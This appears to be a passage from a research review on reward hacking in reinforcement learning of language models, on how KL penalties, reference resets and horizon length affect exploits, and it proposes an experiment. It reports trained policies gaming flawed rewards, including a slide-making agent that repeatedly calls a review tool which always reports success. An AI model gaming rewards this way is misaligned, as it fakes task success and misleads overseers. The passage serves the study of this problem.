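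The penalty can even preserve hacks. If every answer that passes a check earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of all passing answers by the same factor, so the ratio of correct answers to exploits stays the same as in the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where training without a strong penalty suppressed the exploits. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, training makes exploits more common, and the penalty would help.

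Results depend on the path of training as well as the policy's final distance from the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. In theory, $i$ rounds of replacement lead to the same optimum as a fixed reference with a penalty of $\beta/i$. In practice, the resets gave better results than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened on the same $\beta/i$ schedule.

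*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy in multi-turn conversations with a simulated user. The reward model's score kept rising, while the score on a separate evaluation rose and then fell. The curves resembled those from single-response training, and the policy exploited the same patterns. Interaction did not prevent reward hacking, but this comparison does not show that it made the problem worse.

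A slide-making agent in *Learning to Present* (2026) was trained without a KL penalty and ended up repeatedly calling a tool that reviews the slides. The tool always reported success, and every successful step earned 0.01 points. The paper lists the missing penalty among three causes but does not test whether adding one would have helped. A penalty might not have been enough, because after several identical calls the reference model may also predict another, just as Mixtral predicted more silence after repeated silence.

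None of these experiments varies the horizon and the KL distance separately. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may worsen over longer horizons, but leaves multi-turn training to future work.

Researchers could settle the question by building tasks of 5, 15 and 50 turns, with a flawed reward for training and an accurate one for evaluation. Agents could exploit the flaw in a single turn on some tasks, but would have to set up the exploit several turns in advance on others. At each length, researchers would train agents to several total KL distances and measure the true reward and the frequency of irreversible mistakes. If these depended only on the total distance, developers could set a KL budget on short tasks and keep it for long ones. If agents did worse on longer tasks at the same distance, the budget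 would have to shrink with length, or the penalty would have to apply to the states the agent reaches. Running MONA on the same tasks would show how much of the damage comes from hacks set up in advance, which a KL budget does not specifically target.
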